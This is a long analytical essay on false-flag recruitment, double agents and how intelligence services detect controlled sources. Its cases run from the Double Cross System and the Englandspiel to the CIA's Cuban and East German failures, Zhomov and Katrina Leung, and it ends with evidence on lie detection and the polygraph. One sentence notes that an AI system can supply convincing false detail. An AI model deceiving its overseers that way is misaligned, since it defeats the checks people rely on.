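On 13 February 2017, Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam at Kuala Lumpur airport. Kim, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died soon afterwards. Both women said they thought they were in a prank show. In the preceding weeks, men posing as producers had paid them to play similar tricks on strangers with harmless liquids. Malaysian prosecutors argued that the women knew the liquid was dangerous, and pointed out that they had hurried to wash their hands. In 2019 the prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah and accepted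 Huong's guilty plea to a lesser charge, so no court finally decided what the women had known.

The IRA's paid tasks were less dangerous and often stranger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it paid a Florida woman more than $1,000 to attend two rallies dressed as Hillary Clinton in a prison jumpsuit. It also recruited somebody to walk around New York as Santa Claus in a Donald Trump mask. VICE's *How Russian Trolls Screwed With America, According to the Mueller Report* recounts that in May 2016, IRA staff posing as activists got Americans to photograph themselves with signs reading "Happy 55th Birthday Dear Boss". Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the IRA, turned 55 on 1 June, so the signs were a clue to the sponsor, but only for somebody who already knew about him.

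### Recruits who already agree

A sponsor has less to disguise when the recruit already shares its goals. To organise a rally, the IRA announced it through an account with an established following. It then messaged followers to invite them, and asked one who showed interest to act as coordinator. The account's operator usually claimed to be unable to attend because of another commitment or because they were elsewhere in the United States. The IRA then referred journalists to the coordinator, and after the event posted photographs of it to attract more followers.

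Mueller's investigators identified dozens of these rallies, beginning with a "confederate rally" in November 2015. Some drew hundreds of people and others hardly anyone. One IRA spreadsheet listed more than 100 Americans recruited through Instagram, along with their tasks. Facebook had shut the IRA's accounts by August 2017, and the Justice Department indicted Prigozhin and 12 IRA employees in February 2018, according to PBS's *5 new details in Mueller’s report about Russian election interference*.

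The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the IRA cites the analyst Clint Watts, who distinguished between Americans who spread Russian propaganda unknowingly, sympathisers who act of their own accord, and people whom Russia manipulates into illegal or clandestine acts. Watts argued that it may not matter which group somebody belongs to, as long as the message spreads, but it does affect whether they can notice that they are being used. A rally coordinator who supports the cause doesn't feel they are acting against their own judgment, and some coordinators might have held a similar rally anyway. In that case, the IRA had deceived them about who their partner was without changing their opinions. Their sincerity also didn't show that they were acting independently, because the IRA had looked for coordinators among people who were already sympathetic.

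Sponsors can also pretend to share a recruit's views. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes an arson plot in which the first attempt failed. The Russian handlers then offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived in the target house.

### How many saboteurs in Europe knew?

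European countries expelled many Russian agents after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Sahuquillo (2026), in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*, reports that Russia has outsourced operations to people it finds online. A German security source told reporters for OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* that such recruits "often don't even know who they are working for" and may be unable to tell whether it is a secret service or organised crime, because the orders pass through long chains of middlemen. Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026), a Lithuanian account of an investigation by several European broadcasters, describes recruits who get isolated tasks and often don't fully know whom they serve.

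The available counts suggest that ignorance was less common than these descriptions imply. ICCT and GLOBSEC, another think tank, published a first dataset of 131 perpetrators in September 2025. Daly reports in *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks* that more than half of them knew whom they were working for. It is unclear how many of the others did not know and how many the researchers could not classify.

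By February 2026, ICCT had counted 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators. The update gives no new figure for the overall share who knew whom they served, but this varied between groups. Of 26 people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance, 25 knew that they were acting for Russian intelligence. By contrast, a group of 25 recruits aged 21 or younger often did not know who the real client was. Recruiters reached them through TikTok and Telegram and sometimes presented the tasks as a game in which they had to collect information or deliver items.

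Recruits often began with small sums for simple jobs and moved on to larger sums for arson or explosives. A recruit may therefore have started without knowing whom they served and worked it out later, and a single label of "knew" or "did not know" would hide that change. Schuurman (2026), in *Russia's low-level agents*, studied 145 people and found that more than a third took part in several operations, so many had time to work it out. Schuurman also found that the networks were compartmentalised, so even recruits who served longer would not necessarily have learned who was at the top.

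Some tasks gave recruits better clues than others about whom they served. Someone asked by an anonymous account to burn a truck with Ukrainian number plates can guess who might want it burned, while a teenager given a list of places to photograph has fewer clues.

### What the recruits could have noticed

| Case | Task | What recruits believed | Possible cues | How long it lasted | How the truth came out |
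|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgarten, Austria | Report on Austrian foreign policy | They were helping West Germany | A friendship that turned into paid journalism and then spying; some questions about Soviet affairs | More than a year | The KGB told him, though not the whole truth |
| "K", North Africa | Help with a secret operation at a US consulate | They were helping the host country's security service | Few, since the recruiter really belonged to that service | Unknown | The Americans found the hiding places but not the sponsor; a KGB study describes the case |
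| US National Student Association | Run a student organisation | It was independent | The fundraiser could not deal with certain funders | About 15 years | The president told the fundraiser, who told the press |
| Americans engaged by the IRA | Organise rallies, wear costumes, teach classes | They were working with American activists | Organisers who never appeared; odd requests | November 2015 to mid-2017 for the rallies and classes | Journalists, Facebook and US investigators exposed it |
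| Killing of Kim Jong-nam | Smear liquid on a stranger's face | By their account, it was a prank show | Little proof that a show existed; the need to wash their hands, if prosecutors were right | Several weeks | Kim died and police arrested the women |
| Saboteurs in Europe since 2022 | Photograph sites, deliver parcels, start fires | More than half of the first 131 knew; others thought they had a different client | Anonymous recruiters; targets with links to Ukraine | From one task to several operations | Mostly arrests and investigations |

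None of these accounts describes an unwitting recruit who identified the sponsor without help, though Wood came closest. Most of the cues look stronger in hindsight than they would have at the time. Genuine volunteers also miss their own events, and the president of a genuine association may prefer to deal with important donors alone. An activist who broke off contact with every online organiser who failed to turn up would have avoided the IRA, but would also have rejected many real activists. The case histories leave out honest dealings, so they don't show how often any of these cues would raise a false alarm.

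The evidence that could have distinguished the false sponsor from a real one was mostly outside the relationship with the recruiter. West German intelligence had a file recording Baumgarten's refusal to cooperate. The student association's president knew where the money came from. In both cases, a second source revealed much more than closer attention to the recruiter's or funder's own account would have.

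### The "extremely rare bird"

These cases are compatible with Begoum's remark in *Observations on the Double Agent*, a formerly secret CIA article, that "the unwitting double agent is an extremely rare bird," because he had a much narrower case in mind. He defines a double agent as someone who has a working relationship with two intelligence services. The unwitting kind thinks he is serving one of them while the other is using him to damage it.

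An example would be a Soviet spy who reports to Moscow in good faith while the CIA arranges for him to find misleading documents. The CIA would have to deceive someone alert to deception and keep his Soviet handler from noticing. Begoum says such cases are rare because they require exceptional skill. His remark does not apply to the IRA's activists, who had no knowing relationship with any intelligence service, or to Baumgarten, who worked for only one. Begoum also gives no figures, and the CIA could have counted only the cases it ran or discovered.

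Some evidence suggests that ordinary false-flag recruitment also used to be uncommon. In its 1988 study, the KGB complained that its stations in North Africa hardly ever used false flags. It blamed this mainly on a shortage of suitable recruiters, who took two or three years to find and train. From 1980 to 1983, such recruiters brought in only 15% of the agents in the network, while KGB officers themselves brought in more than 80%. The IRA needed no such recruiters. Its employees could contact Americans from an office in St Petersburg, and they lost little if they failed to convince one. How rare unwitting service is therefore depends partly on how much time and money it takes to maintain a false identity, and it takes far less now than when Begoum wrote.

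### What case histories leave out

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because the undiscovered ones are missing. Nothing in the KGB's study suggests that "L" ever learned who had received her information, and without that study there might be no public record of her. Records of recent cases are also incomplete. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its 2026 update, 29 predated the latest monitoring period, largely because many plots become public only when an investigation ends. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and they rarely identify the perpetrators.

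Cases where someone noticed are also likely to be missing. An activist who found an organiser's excuses suspicious and stopped replying would usually leave no trace beyond an unanswered message. The table lists people the sponsor managed to engage, so we can infer little from their failure to notice about how many others had doubts and stayed away.

People who are caught have a reason to claim they didn't know whom they were serving. For the two women in Kuala Lumpur, that claim could have determined whether the death was treated as murder or as an accident. An activist who had suspected a foreign sponsor would also be embarrassed to admit it. Investigators can sometimes disprove a claim of ignorance with messages or payments, but failing to find incriminating messages does not prove that the person was deceived.

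These problems can push the figures in opposite directions. Suppose 100 recruits know their sponsor and 100 don't. Police catch 40 of those who know and 20 of those who don't, perhaps because those who know take on more conspicuous attacks. If everyone tells the truth, the recorded share who knew is 40 out of 60, or 67%. If half of those 40 successfully pretend that they didn't know, it drops to 20 out of 60, or 33%, though the true share among all recruits is still 50%. The finding that more than half of the first 131 known perpetrators in Europe knew their employer therefore cannot establish the share among all recruits.

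An experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing in advance whom to deceive, because the record then includes the people who never notice the deception.

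## How often did intelligence services discover that their own sources were controlled?

Most of the recruits described so far had little reason to look for a hidden sponsor, but handlers are expected to check their sources. Handlers also keep files, and in several countries a war, a defection or the fall of a government later revealed the other side's account. In those cases we can compare what a service believed about its sources with what was true.

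### German agents in Britain

During the Second World War the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent spies to Britain. MI5, the British security service, caught them and persuaded many to keep reporting under its control. From January 1941 a committee under the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman decided which true and false information these agents could send. Masterman claimed in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, a secret report from the end of the war, that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

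The most successful of these agents was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard code-named Garbo. He invented a network of 27 sub-agents, which the Germans funded. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, he reported that the landing was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. German commanders kept large forces there for weeks. The attack near Calais never came, but the Germans still awarded him the Iron Cross.

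The Abwehr had earlier grounds for suspicion. In 1941 Arthur Owens, one of the first double agents, told MI5 that he had confessed to his German handler. If he really had, the Abwehr should have doubted every agent connected with him, yet it went on trusting some of them. An Abwehr officer's standing depended on having agents in Britain, so he had little to gain by denouncing them. The British could also read much of the Abwehr's coded radio traffic, so they could see which stories the handlers believed and adjust the next ones.

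Masterman's claim comes from the side that ran the deception, but it has better support than most such claims because the British could check it against the decrypted messages and captured German files. The best-known exception is Jan Willem Ter Braak, a Dutchman who parachuted into Britain in autumn 1940 and lived undetected for months before killing himself in Cambridge. The Abwehr never discovered that the British controlled its network, and the public learned of it when Masterman published his report in 1972.

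In the CIA article on double agents, Begoum advises that only a competent and sophisticated service should try to run even one. But Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* describes how the Office of Strategic Services, a new American agency with little experience, ran its own double agents in 1944 and 1945.

### Radio messages from the Netherlands

The Germans did the same thing to the British in the Netherlands. In March 1942 they arrested Huub Lauwers, a radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent agents and weapons into occupied Europe. They made him keep transmitting to London, and SOE replied with plans for more parachute drops. German soldiers met the new agents as they landed and took over their radios too. The Germans captured more than 50 agents in the operation, known as the *Englandspiel* ("England game"), and most of them died in captivity.

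SOE gave each operator a *security check*, a deliberate mistake to make at an agreed place in every message. Leaving it out signalled that the enemy had caught him. Lauwers left his out after he was caught, but London continued to communicate with him as before.

The officers in London had an excuse for overlooking the missing check, since free agents sometimes forgot their checks and bad reception could garble the letters that contained them. Missing checks therefore caused false alarms, which gave the officers a reason to test Lauwers another way, such as by asking him a question only he could answer. By dismissing the omission as carelessness, they made the check useless, because they would have accepted his messages with or without it.

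SOE agents encoded messages by hand, often in hiding, and their mistakes regularly made messages unreadable. Leo Marks, who was in charge of the agents' codes, noticed that the Dutch agents hardly ever made such mistakes. He suspected that somebody was encoding their messages at leisure, at a desk.

If one message in ten from a free agent were unreadable, and mistakes occurred independently, the chance of receiving 50 readable messages in a row would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Because no single clean message is suspicious, the pattern was visible only to someone who read the traffic from many agents and knew how often those in other countries made mistakes. Careful training could also have produced clean messages, so 0.5% is not the probability that the Dutch agents were free.

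In his memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide* (1998), Marks recalled that a British operator also tried ending a transmission with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", as German operators did. The supposed Dutch agent immediately replied with "HH". Marks was writing half a century later and had good reason to emphasize his own doubts, but even by his account they did not stop the drops.

Two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison in August 1943 and reached Switzerland that November. The Germans used the captured radios to tell London that the two men had gone over to the Gestapo, and the British locked them up when they reached England. On 1 April 1944 the Germans ended the deception themselves with a mocking, unencrypted message.

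### Cuba and East Germany

In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and told the CIA that about four dozen of its Cuban recruits had been working for Fidel Castro's government. Cuban state television then broadcast a documentary about 27 of them and showed the communications and photographic equipment the CIA had supplied. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) says the deception lasted almost three decades. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* says 40 years, which is impossible because Castro had taken power only 28 years before the defection.

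The Cubans kept working on the method after Aspillaga exposed it. García Vázquez (2018) describes a file from the Stasi, East Germany's security service, in which a Cuban lieutenant colonel asked the East Germans in March 1989 how the CIA vetted agents from socialist countries and how to train double agents to get past that vetting.

Markus Wolf, the Stasi's former foreign intelligence chief, wrote that by the late 1980s every CIA agent who had worked in East Germany had either started out under Stasi control or come under it later. Two other Stasi officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, wrote in 2009 that they could detect every CIA operation in East Germany. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, accepts these accounts in his article *Doubles Troubles* (2016). He argues that the CIA recruited double agents "on an industrial scale", and according to the Washington Free Beacon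 he counts nearly 100 across Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union.

The Stasi's officers could count the agents they had sent or caught, but not those they had never found. They also had an interest in describing their service as unbeatable, particularly after the state it protected had collapsed. "Detected" is a weaker claim than "controlled", because a security service can know about an operation without running the agent in it.

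American officials had the opposite interest, which makes their agreement more persuasive. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, said the failure had lasted more than 20 years. Robert Gates, a former director, said double agents had duped the agency in both countries. Neither statement proves that every source in East Germany was controlled.

The Stasi could also be deceived. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2022) is based on interviews with a double agent who worked against it for the Dutch security service and the CIA from the 1960s to the 1990s. His career doesn't contradict what Wolf wrote about agents inside East Germany.

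Fischer sued the CIA in 1996, claiming that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. He also claims more than most of his evidence supports. The blog post *Well that was fast…* (2016) quotes his belief that Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer whom the CIA regards as one of its most valuable spies, was a double agent too. But a transcript from the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, records the head of the KGB reporting in 1986 that Tolkachev had been executed. It would be strange to stage such a report for a secret meeting. Fischer's case is strong for Cuba and East Germany, where both sides acknowledge that control was widespread, but much weaker where he relies on his own inference.

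Control on this scale also defeats one of the most common checks on a source, seeing whether other sources agree. The check works only if the opponent doesn't control the other sources too, because a service that controls them all can make their reports match. Garbo's 27 sub-agents could confirm one another's reports, and so could the captured radios in the Netherlands.

### A volunteer on the night train

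In June 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, sold the KGB the identities of more than a dozen Soviet agents working for the United States. As those agents disappeared, the CIA badly wanted to know why, and the KGB sent someone to offer an explanation. Alexander Orleans reconstructs the operation from public sources in a 2025 article for the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*.

In May 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov, the KGB officer in charge of following CIA staff around Moscow, approached the CIA's Moscow station chief, Jack Downing, on the overnight train to Leningrad. Zhomov gave him a long note offering to spy, along with surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. Zhomov was a *dangle*, a false volunteer whom one service sends in the hope that another will recruit him.

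Much of what he supplied was true. He warned that the KGB was about to send several other dangles, and they arrived over the next few months as he had described. He also accurately listed the sources the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986. But he lied about how they had been caught, crediting superb KGB surveillance and careless CIA work, which gave the CIA less reason to look for a traitor.

Zhomov, a KGB staff officer, also benefited from a CIA rule of thumb that the KGB never used its own staff officers as dangles. James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief until 1974, had suspected nearly all Soviet volunteers. In 1971 another officer, Burton Gerber, reviewed cases that Angleton had condemned and concluded that most had probably been genuine. Gerber also found no case in which the KGB had dangled a staff officer, presumably because it feared a real defection, and his colleagues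 turned this finding into the rule. Ames coached the KGB on improving its dangles, and Orleans thinks he probably passed on the rule.

Gerber, by then head of the Soviet division, was suspicious from the start. He and his deputy accepted Zhomov because they reasoned that a genuine volunteer would be valuable, while a false one would at least show what the KGB wanted them to believe. The choice was defensible, but to protect Zhomov, the Moscow station had to treat the other dangles as real, and they soon took up most of its time.

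The doubts grew. Zhomov decided when each contact took place, and he communicated mainly by leaving papers in Downing's briefcase, so nobody could question him at length. He answered test questions vaguely and promised to tell more once the CIA had got him out of the country, but he never asked when that would be. Some of the division's leaders opposed asking him sharper questions for fear of making him angry. Zhomov had given his failing marriage as one reason for wanting to leave, but in November 1989 a KGB defector, Sergey Papushin, recognised his photograph and said that he was happily married.

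By April 1990 five people at headquarters were voting informally after each exchange on whether Zhomov was genuine. A majority said he was in only about half of the votes. Further discussion of the same evidence wasn't settling the question, so the CIA offered him what he said he wanted. It sent him an altered American passport and a plan to travel through Estonia to Helsinki that July.

Zhomov didn't turn up for the ferry. A few days later, on the same night train, a man who may have been Zhomov slipped the new station chief's wife a furious note saying that the plan was too dangerous. The couple then saw Zhomov openly following them with the KGB's surveillance team, and the division concluded that the KGB had controlled him all along. A frightened but genuine source might also have missed the ferry, so seeing him with the surveillance team was important evidence. The test had taken three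 years to arrange and had shown the KGB an escape route.

In 1989, partly because of what Zhomov had said about dangles, the CIA discounted information from Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Soviet volunteer. Like the German messages about Dourlein and Ubbink, Zhomov's reports made a controlled source seem more credible than an honest one.

### Ninety-five reports without a warning

Other Soviet and Russian sources kept supplying the CIA with military and political information. In October 1995, the agency's director disclosed in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (Deutch, 1995) that officials had received sensitive reports without being told that the sources were known or suspected to be under KGB control.

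Deutch gave figures that December. According to Risen, in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, 35 reports came from sources the CIA knew to be double agents, and another 60 from sources it suspected. Agency rules allowed officers to distribute such information if they clearly stated where it came from, but they had not done so properly in these 95 reports. Deutch said that three went to the president. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had earlier said that presidents received 11 of the 35 reports from known double agents.

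The readers could not allow for a bias they didn't know about. Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) reports that tainted information led the CIA and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian military capability, and that Deutch thought it had substantially shaped the debate. Specter suggested it might have led to billions of dollars of spending on unnecessary weapons. The evidence for Specter's suggestion is weaker. Risen reports that the damage assessment found effects on weapons programmes ranging from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin", and no major case of the Soviets manoeuvring arms negotiators into a concession.

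Powers, in *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*, argues that officers left the warnings out to hide the loss of their real spies, because a president who stopped receiving reports would have asked what had happened. He offers no document showing this, and three former directors denied knowing that the sources were controlled. A less sinister explanation is that the officers who wrote the reports thought they could separate good information from bad, and that a warning would make readers ignore the good. The Pentagon was also pressing them for more reports. Officers could have had all of these motives at once, and each was a reason to send the reports without a warning.

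According to Fischer, the CIA defended itself by saying that its controlled sources had supplied some good intelligence. That is surely right, since a source who only lied would not last long. The British let Garbo warn the Germans about the Normandy landings, with the warning timed to arrive too late to help them. This gave him more credibility when he later sent his message about Calais. Zhomov's forecast of the other dangles was also accurate, and the CIA wasted months acting on it.

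A true report from a controlled source can still be useful to a reader who knows that the opponent chose to send it. Such a reader can allow for that choice, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge allows for the prosecutor's choice of investigation. Readers of the 95 reports could not do so because they were not told that the sources were controlled. The defence therefore justifies listening to controlled sources, but not removing the label that identifies them as controlled.

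### The handler and Katrina Leung

In the Soviet cases the source deceived the handler from a distance, but Katrina Leung had a personal hold on hers. The FBI recruited Leung, a well-connected Los Angeles businesswoman, in December 1982 to report on China. Her handler, Special Agent James J. Smith, began an affair with her the following August, and he continued the affair and remained her handler until he retired in November 2000. The FBI paid her more than $1.7 million. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight* (2006) lists what the bureau learned during those years.

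In 1987 Leung asked a Chinese consular official to call her from a public telephone. The agent investigating this closed the inquiry when he or she found that Leung was an FBI source. In June 1990 the FBI received a report that Leung had told Chinese officials about an ongoing secret technical operation. Ten months later it learned that she was using an alias to talk to a Chinese handler and was passing on details of FBI investigations.

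Headquarters held a meeting about the alias. An analyst at the meeting advised keeping Leung as a source, believing that the FBI was gaining more from her than it was giving away, but nobody had told him about the earlier disclosure or how much she had revealed in the later one. The managers left Smith to deal with it. According to his notes, Leung admitted that she had been giving China information since China discovered that she worked for the FBI, and she refused to take a lie-detector test. Smith told headquarters that he had resolved the matter. He later admitted that he was the source of whatever she had passed on, and that he had feared an inquiry would expose their affair.

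A more direct warning came in 1992, when a source reported that China had a double agent "working in the FBI", a woman named Katrina. An inexperienced agent left her name out of the message to headquarters, which then sent Smith to question the source. Smith dismissed him as a liar and a misogynist. That March, Smith's supervisor had met him at the airport after a trip to London and seen Leung there too, but did not report it.

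At the end of 1995 an analyst noticed that Leung hadn't taken a polygraph for about ten years and drafted an order for one. A new supervisor at headquarters softened the order into a suggestion, and Smith ignored it. In 2000 another source reported that Leung was a Chinese agent with a contact inside the FBI. A section chief immediately told Smith. The bureau did not start investigating Leung until May 2001, and it arrested her and Smith in April 2003.

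Some of these warnings were ambiguous when they arrived. Secret contact with Chinese officials was part of Leung's job, because the FBI had wanted China to recruit her so that she could work against it as a double agent. No court established that she had spied for China. A judge dismissed the charge of copying defence documents because of prosecutorial misconduct, and Leung later pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI and filing a false tax return. But the managers did not need proof of espionage to ask how she had learned classified information that nobody had authorised her to have.

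The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended keeping all the warnings about a source in one part of the file and having a second agent regularly attend meetings. Its follow-up (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2013) found that the FBI had substantially revised its oversight of sources, but a government database still listed both recommendations as open in February 2024.

### Failing to detect and failing to act

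The Abwehr believed Garbo, whereas several people at the FBI had evidence against Leung at different times and the bureau continued to rely on her. A service fails to *detect* control if nobody in it recognises the evidence, and fails to *act* if somebody does but the service goes on relying on the source as before.

SOE's Dutch operation and the 95 reports involved failures to act. Marks had told his superiors about his suspicions, and the CIA had already identified the sources of the 35 reports as controlled when officers distributed them. Zhomov's case is mixed. The CIA suspected him early and eventually tested him, but it treated his dangles as genuine for three years. The available accounts of Cuba and East Germany describe failures to detect, although they include little about what individual CIA officers suspected before the exposures.

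The remedy depends on whether a service fails to detect controlled sources or fails to act on warnings. Suppose its checks catch 80% of controlled sources, but it acts on only a quarter of the warnings. It would then protect itself in 20% of cases. Catching every controlled source would raise that to 25%, whereas acting on half the warnings would raise it to 40% without better checks.

In several of these cases, the person who received the warning would suffer if it was right. Smith could have lost his career. The officers running SOE's Dutch operation would have had to admit that they had been dropping agents into German hands. When most of the CIA's Soviet sources vanished in 1985 and 1986, the loss was obvious, yet the CIA's inspector general was "greatly disturbed" by how the agency had managed its response.

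Acting on every warning would also have done harm. Under Angleton, suspicion had paralysed much of the CIA's work against the Soviet bloc, and Gerber's review suggests that most of the sources condemned as a result were honest. Paul Redmond, a later counterintelligence chief whom Orleans quotes, thought that the reaction against Angleton then went so far that controlled sources flourished. After Leung's arrest, the FBI reviewed several dozen of its sources on China and recommended dropping fewer than 10% over doubts about control or reliability. If the real share of bad sources is close to that, a service that dropped every source who was the subject of a rumour would mostly lose good ones.

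### What exposed them

| Case | Scale | Duration | Warning signs | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German agents in Britain | Almost the whole network | Until 1945 | Owens's possible confession; a predicted attack that never came | Britain revealed it after the war |
| SOE in the Netherlands | More than 50 captured agents | March 1942 to late 1943 | Missing security checks; too few coding mistakes | Two prisoners escaped |
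| CIA in Cuba | About four dozen sources | Almost three decades | Little on public record | Aspillaga defected |
| CIA in East Germany | All sources, according to Stasi officers | More than 20 years | Little on public record | Former officials on both sides described it |
| Zhomov | One source, plus the dangles he announced | 1987 to 1990 | Vague answers; a false story about his marriage | The CIA tested his wish to leave |
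| Soviet and Russian reports | 95 reports without proper warnings | 1986 to 1994 | The CIA already knew or suspected | A review after Ames's arrest |
| Leung | One source and her handler | 1982 to 2000 | At least five, starting in 1987 | Another source's report, then an investigation |

Only Zhomov was exposed mainly by a check that the deceived service had designed for that purpose, and a defector's information had helped prompt the check. The review of the 95 reports was also internal, but it began after the damage was done and examined sources whom CIA officers had already doubted. The other exposures depended on people outside the service or on its opponent's decision to talk.

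Not all of that was luck. Recruiting people inside an opposing service is a recognised way to validate sources, because those people may know which sources their service controls. Aspillaga chose to defect, but the CIA was there to receive him and willing to believe him. Like West Germany's file on Baumgarten, his evidence came from outside the relationship between handler and source.

As with the unwitting recruits, these cases cannot yield a detection rate, because many successes are missing as well as many failures. A service that spots a dangle may quietly turn him away, or keep him on to learn what the other side wants. The CIA had correctly identified several KGB dangles before 1985 and was keeping them on for that purpose. Those successes became public because the dangles' names were the first that Ames sold.

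## How well do counterintelligence methods detect deception?

Case histories cannot yield detection rates, but researchers have measured the accuracy of some methods, mainly judging demeanour and the polygraph, by testing them on people they knew to be lying or telling the truth. For other methods, such as planting marked information, the public record consists mostly of successes.

### Judging demeanour

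*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies. At those rates, if one statement in twenty were a lie, about 6% of their accusations would be correct, compared with 5% if they accused people at random.

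Professional experience makes little difference. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* cites average accuracies of 54.5% for people such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and 53.3% for novices. The experiments were harder than a handler's job in some ways, since the typical statement lasted 52 seconds and most of the people assessing them had never seen the speaker before, but easier in another, because few speakers were trained to deceive.

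Lying also produces few observable signs. DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible signs and found that nearly three-quarters had no connection with lying, according to *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*. Looking for nervousness can be less accurate than guessing. In an experiment described in *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*, people who had played smugglers seemed calmer than those who had not, and observers who watched for nervousness were right only 39.2% of the time.

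What people say is more informative. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that people could tell lies from truths when they judged only how detailed a story was, but did no better than chance when they could use any cue. In the most realistic of the paper's nine studies, four interviewers questioned 44 people and believed anyone whose story they rated at least six out of ten for detail. They caught 67% of the liars and wrongly disbelieved 9% of the truth-tellers. In two other studies, the same cue gave overall accuracies of only 59% and 66%.

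This method fails when a liar can give plenty of detail. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, telling observers to look for detail cut the share who recognised a liar from 43% to 23%, but this result depends on a single deceptive interviewee. A controlled source can describe most of his life truthfully, as Zhomov could describe following CIA staff around Moscow. An AI system can produce as much detail as anyone asks for, true or not.

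Interviewers detect deception better when they have evidence that the other person doesn't know they have. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, taught Swedish police trainees to let suspects in a mock theft give a full account before revealing any evidence. Guilty suspects often contradicted the evidence without realising it. The trained interviewers judged about 85% of suspects correctly, compared with about 56% for untrained ones. The method works only if the interviewer already has evidence from another source.

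### The polygraph

A polygraph records signs of arousal, such as changes in heart rate, breathing and sweating, while an examiner asks questions. In the most common type of test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the suspected offence with their reactions to other questions that would make almost anyone uneasy. Stronger reactions to the questions about the offence count as a sign of lying. But an innocent person who fears being disbelieved may react the same way.

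The leading review of the evidence is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It measures accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar's polygraph chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. The median score in the laboratory studies the council examined was 0.86. Examiners in these studies asked about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Screening employees is harder because the examiner has no specific incident to ask about and must use vague questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets.

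The council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, of whom 10 are spies, and generously assumed an accuracy index of 0.90. The examiners must still decide how suspicious a chart has to look before someone fails.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
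| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, investigators would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, or about 200 people for each spy found. At the strict threshold, they would investigate only 41 people, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The strict test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

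Passing the strict test is almost no evidence of loyalty, because about one in 1,245 employees who pass is a spy, compared with one in 1,000 of all employees tested. Doctors often follow up a failed cheap test with a more accurate one, but the council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Repeating the polygraph would help less than it might seem, because somebody who failed out of anxiety may well be anxious again.

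The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. It thought the test might still deter some spies and prompt others to confess, because people believe it works. Supporters say newer research shows the polygraph is at least 90% accurate. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed that research and found that its quality had changed little and that the council's conclusions still stood.

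Countermeasures may lower accuracy further, and spies have more reason than most people to learn them. Aldrich Ames passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while working for Moscow. The KGB had advised him simply to get a good night's sleep, relax and be friendly to the examiner. Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames ignored, report says* describes a draft report by the CIA's inspector general that criticised the examiners for passing him despite signs that he had lied about money.

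Ana Montes, a Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), passed a polygraph in 1994 after about nine years of spying for Cuba. The journalist Jim Popkin reports that the Cubans had taught her to tense certain muscles during the test, though nobody knows whether that is why she passed. Cases like hers show that a spy can pass, but they don't show how often the test misses spies, because they leave out spies who failed and any who avoided jobs that required the test.

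### Questioning a new source

Intelligence services don't rely on the polygraph alone. Begoum lists four questions for an officer deciding whether to run someone as a double agent:

- Has he told you everything?
- Can he keep his access to the other service, and cope with the strain?
- Does the other service trust him?
- Can you control his communications in both directions?

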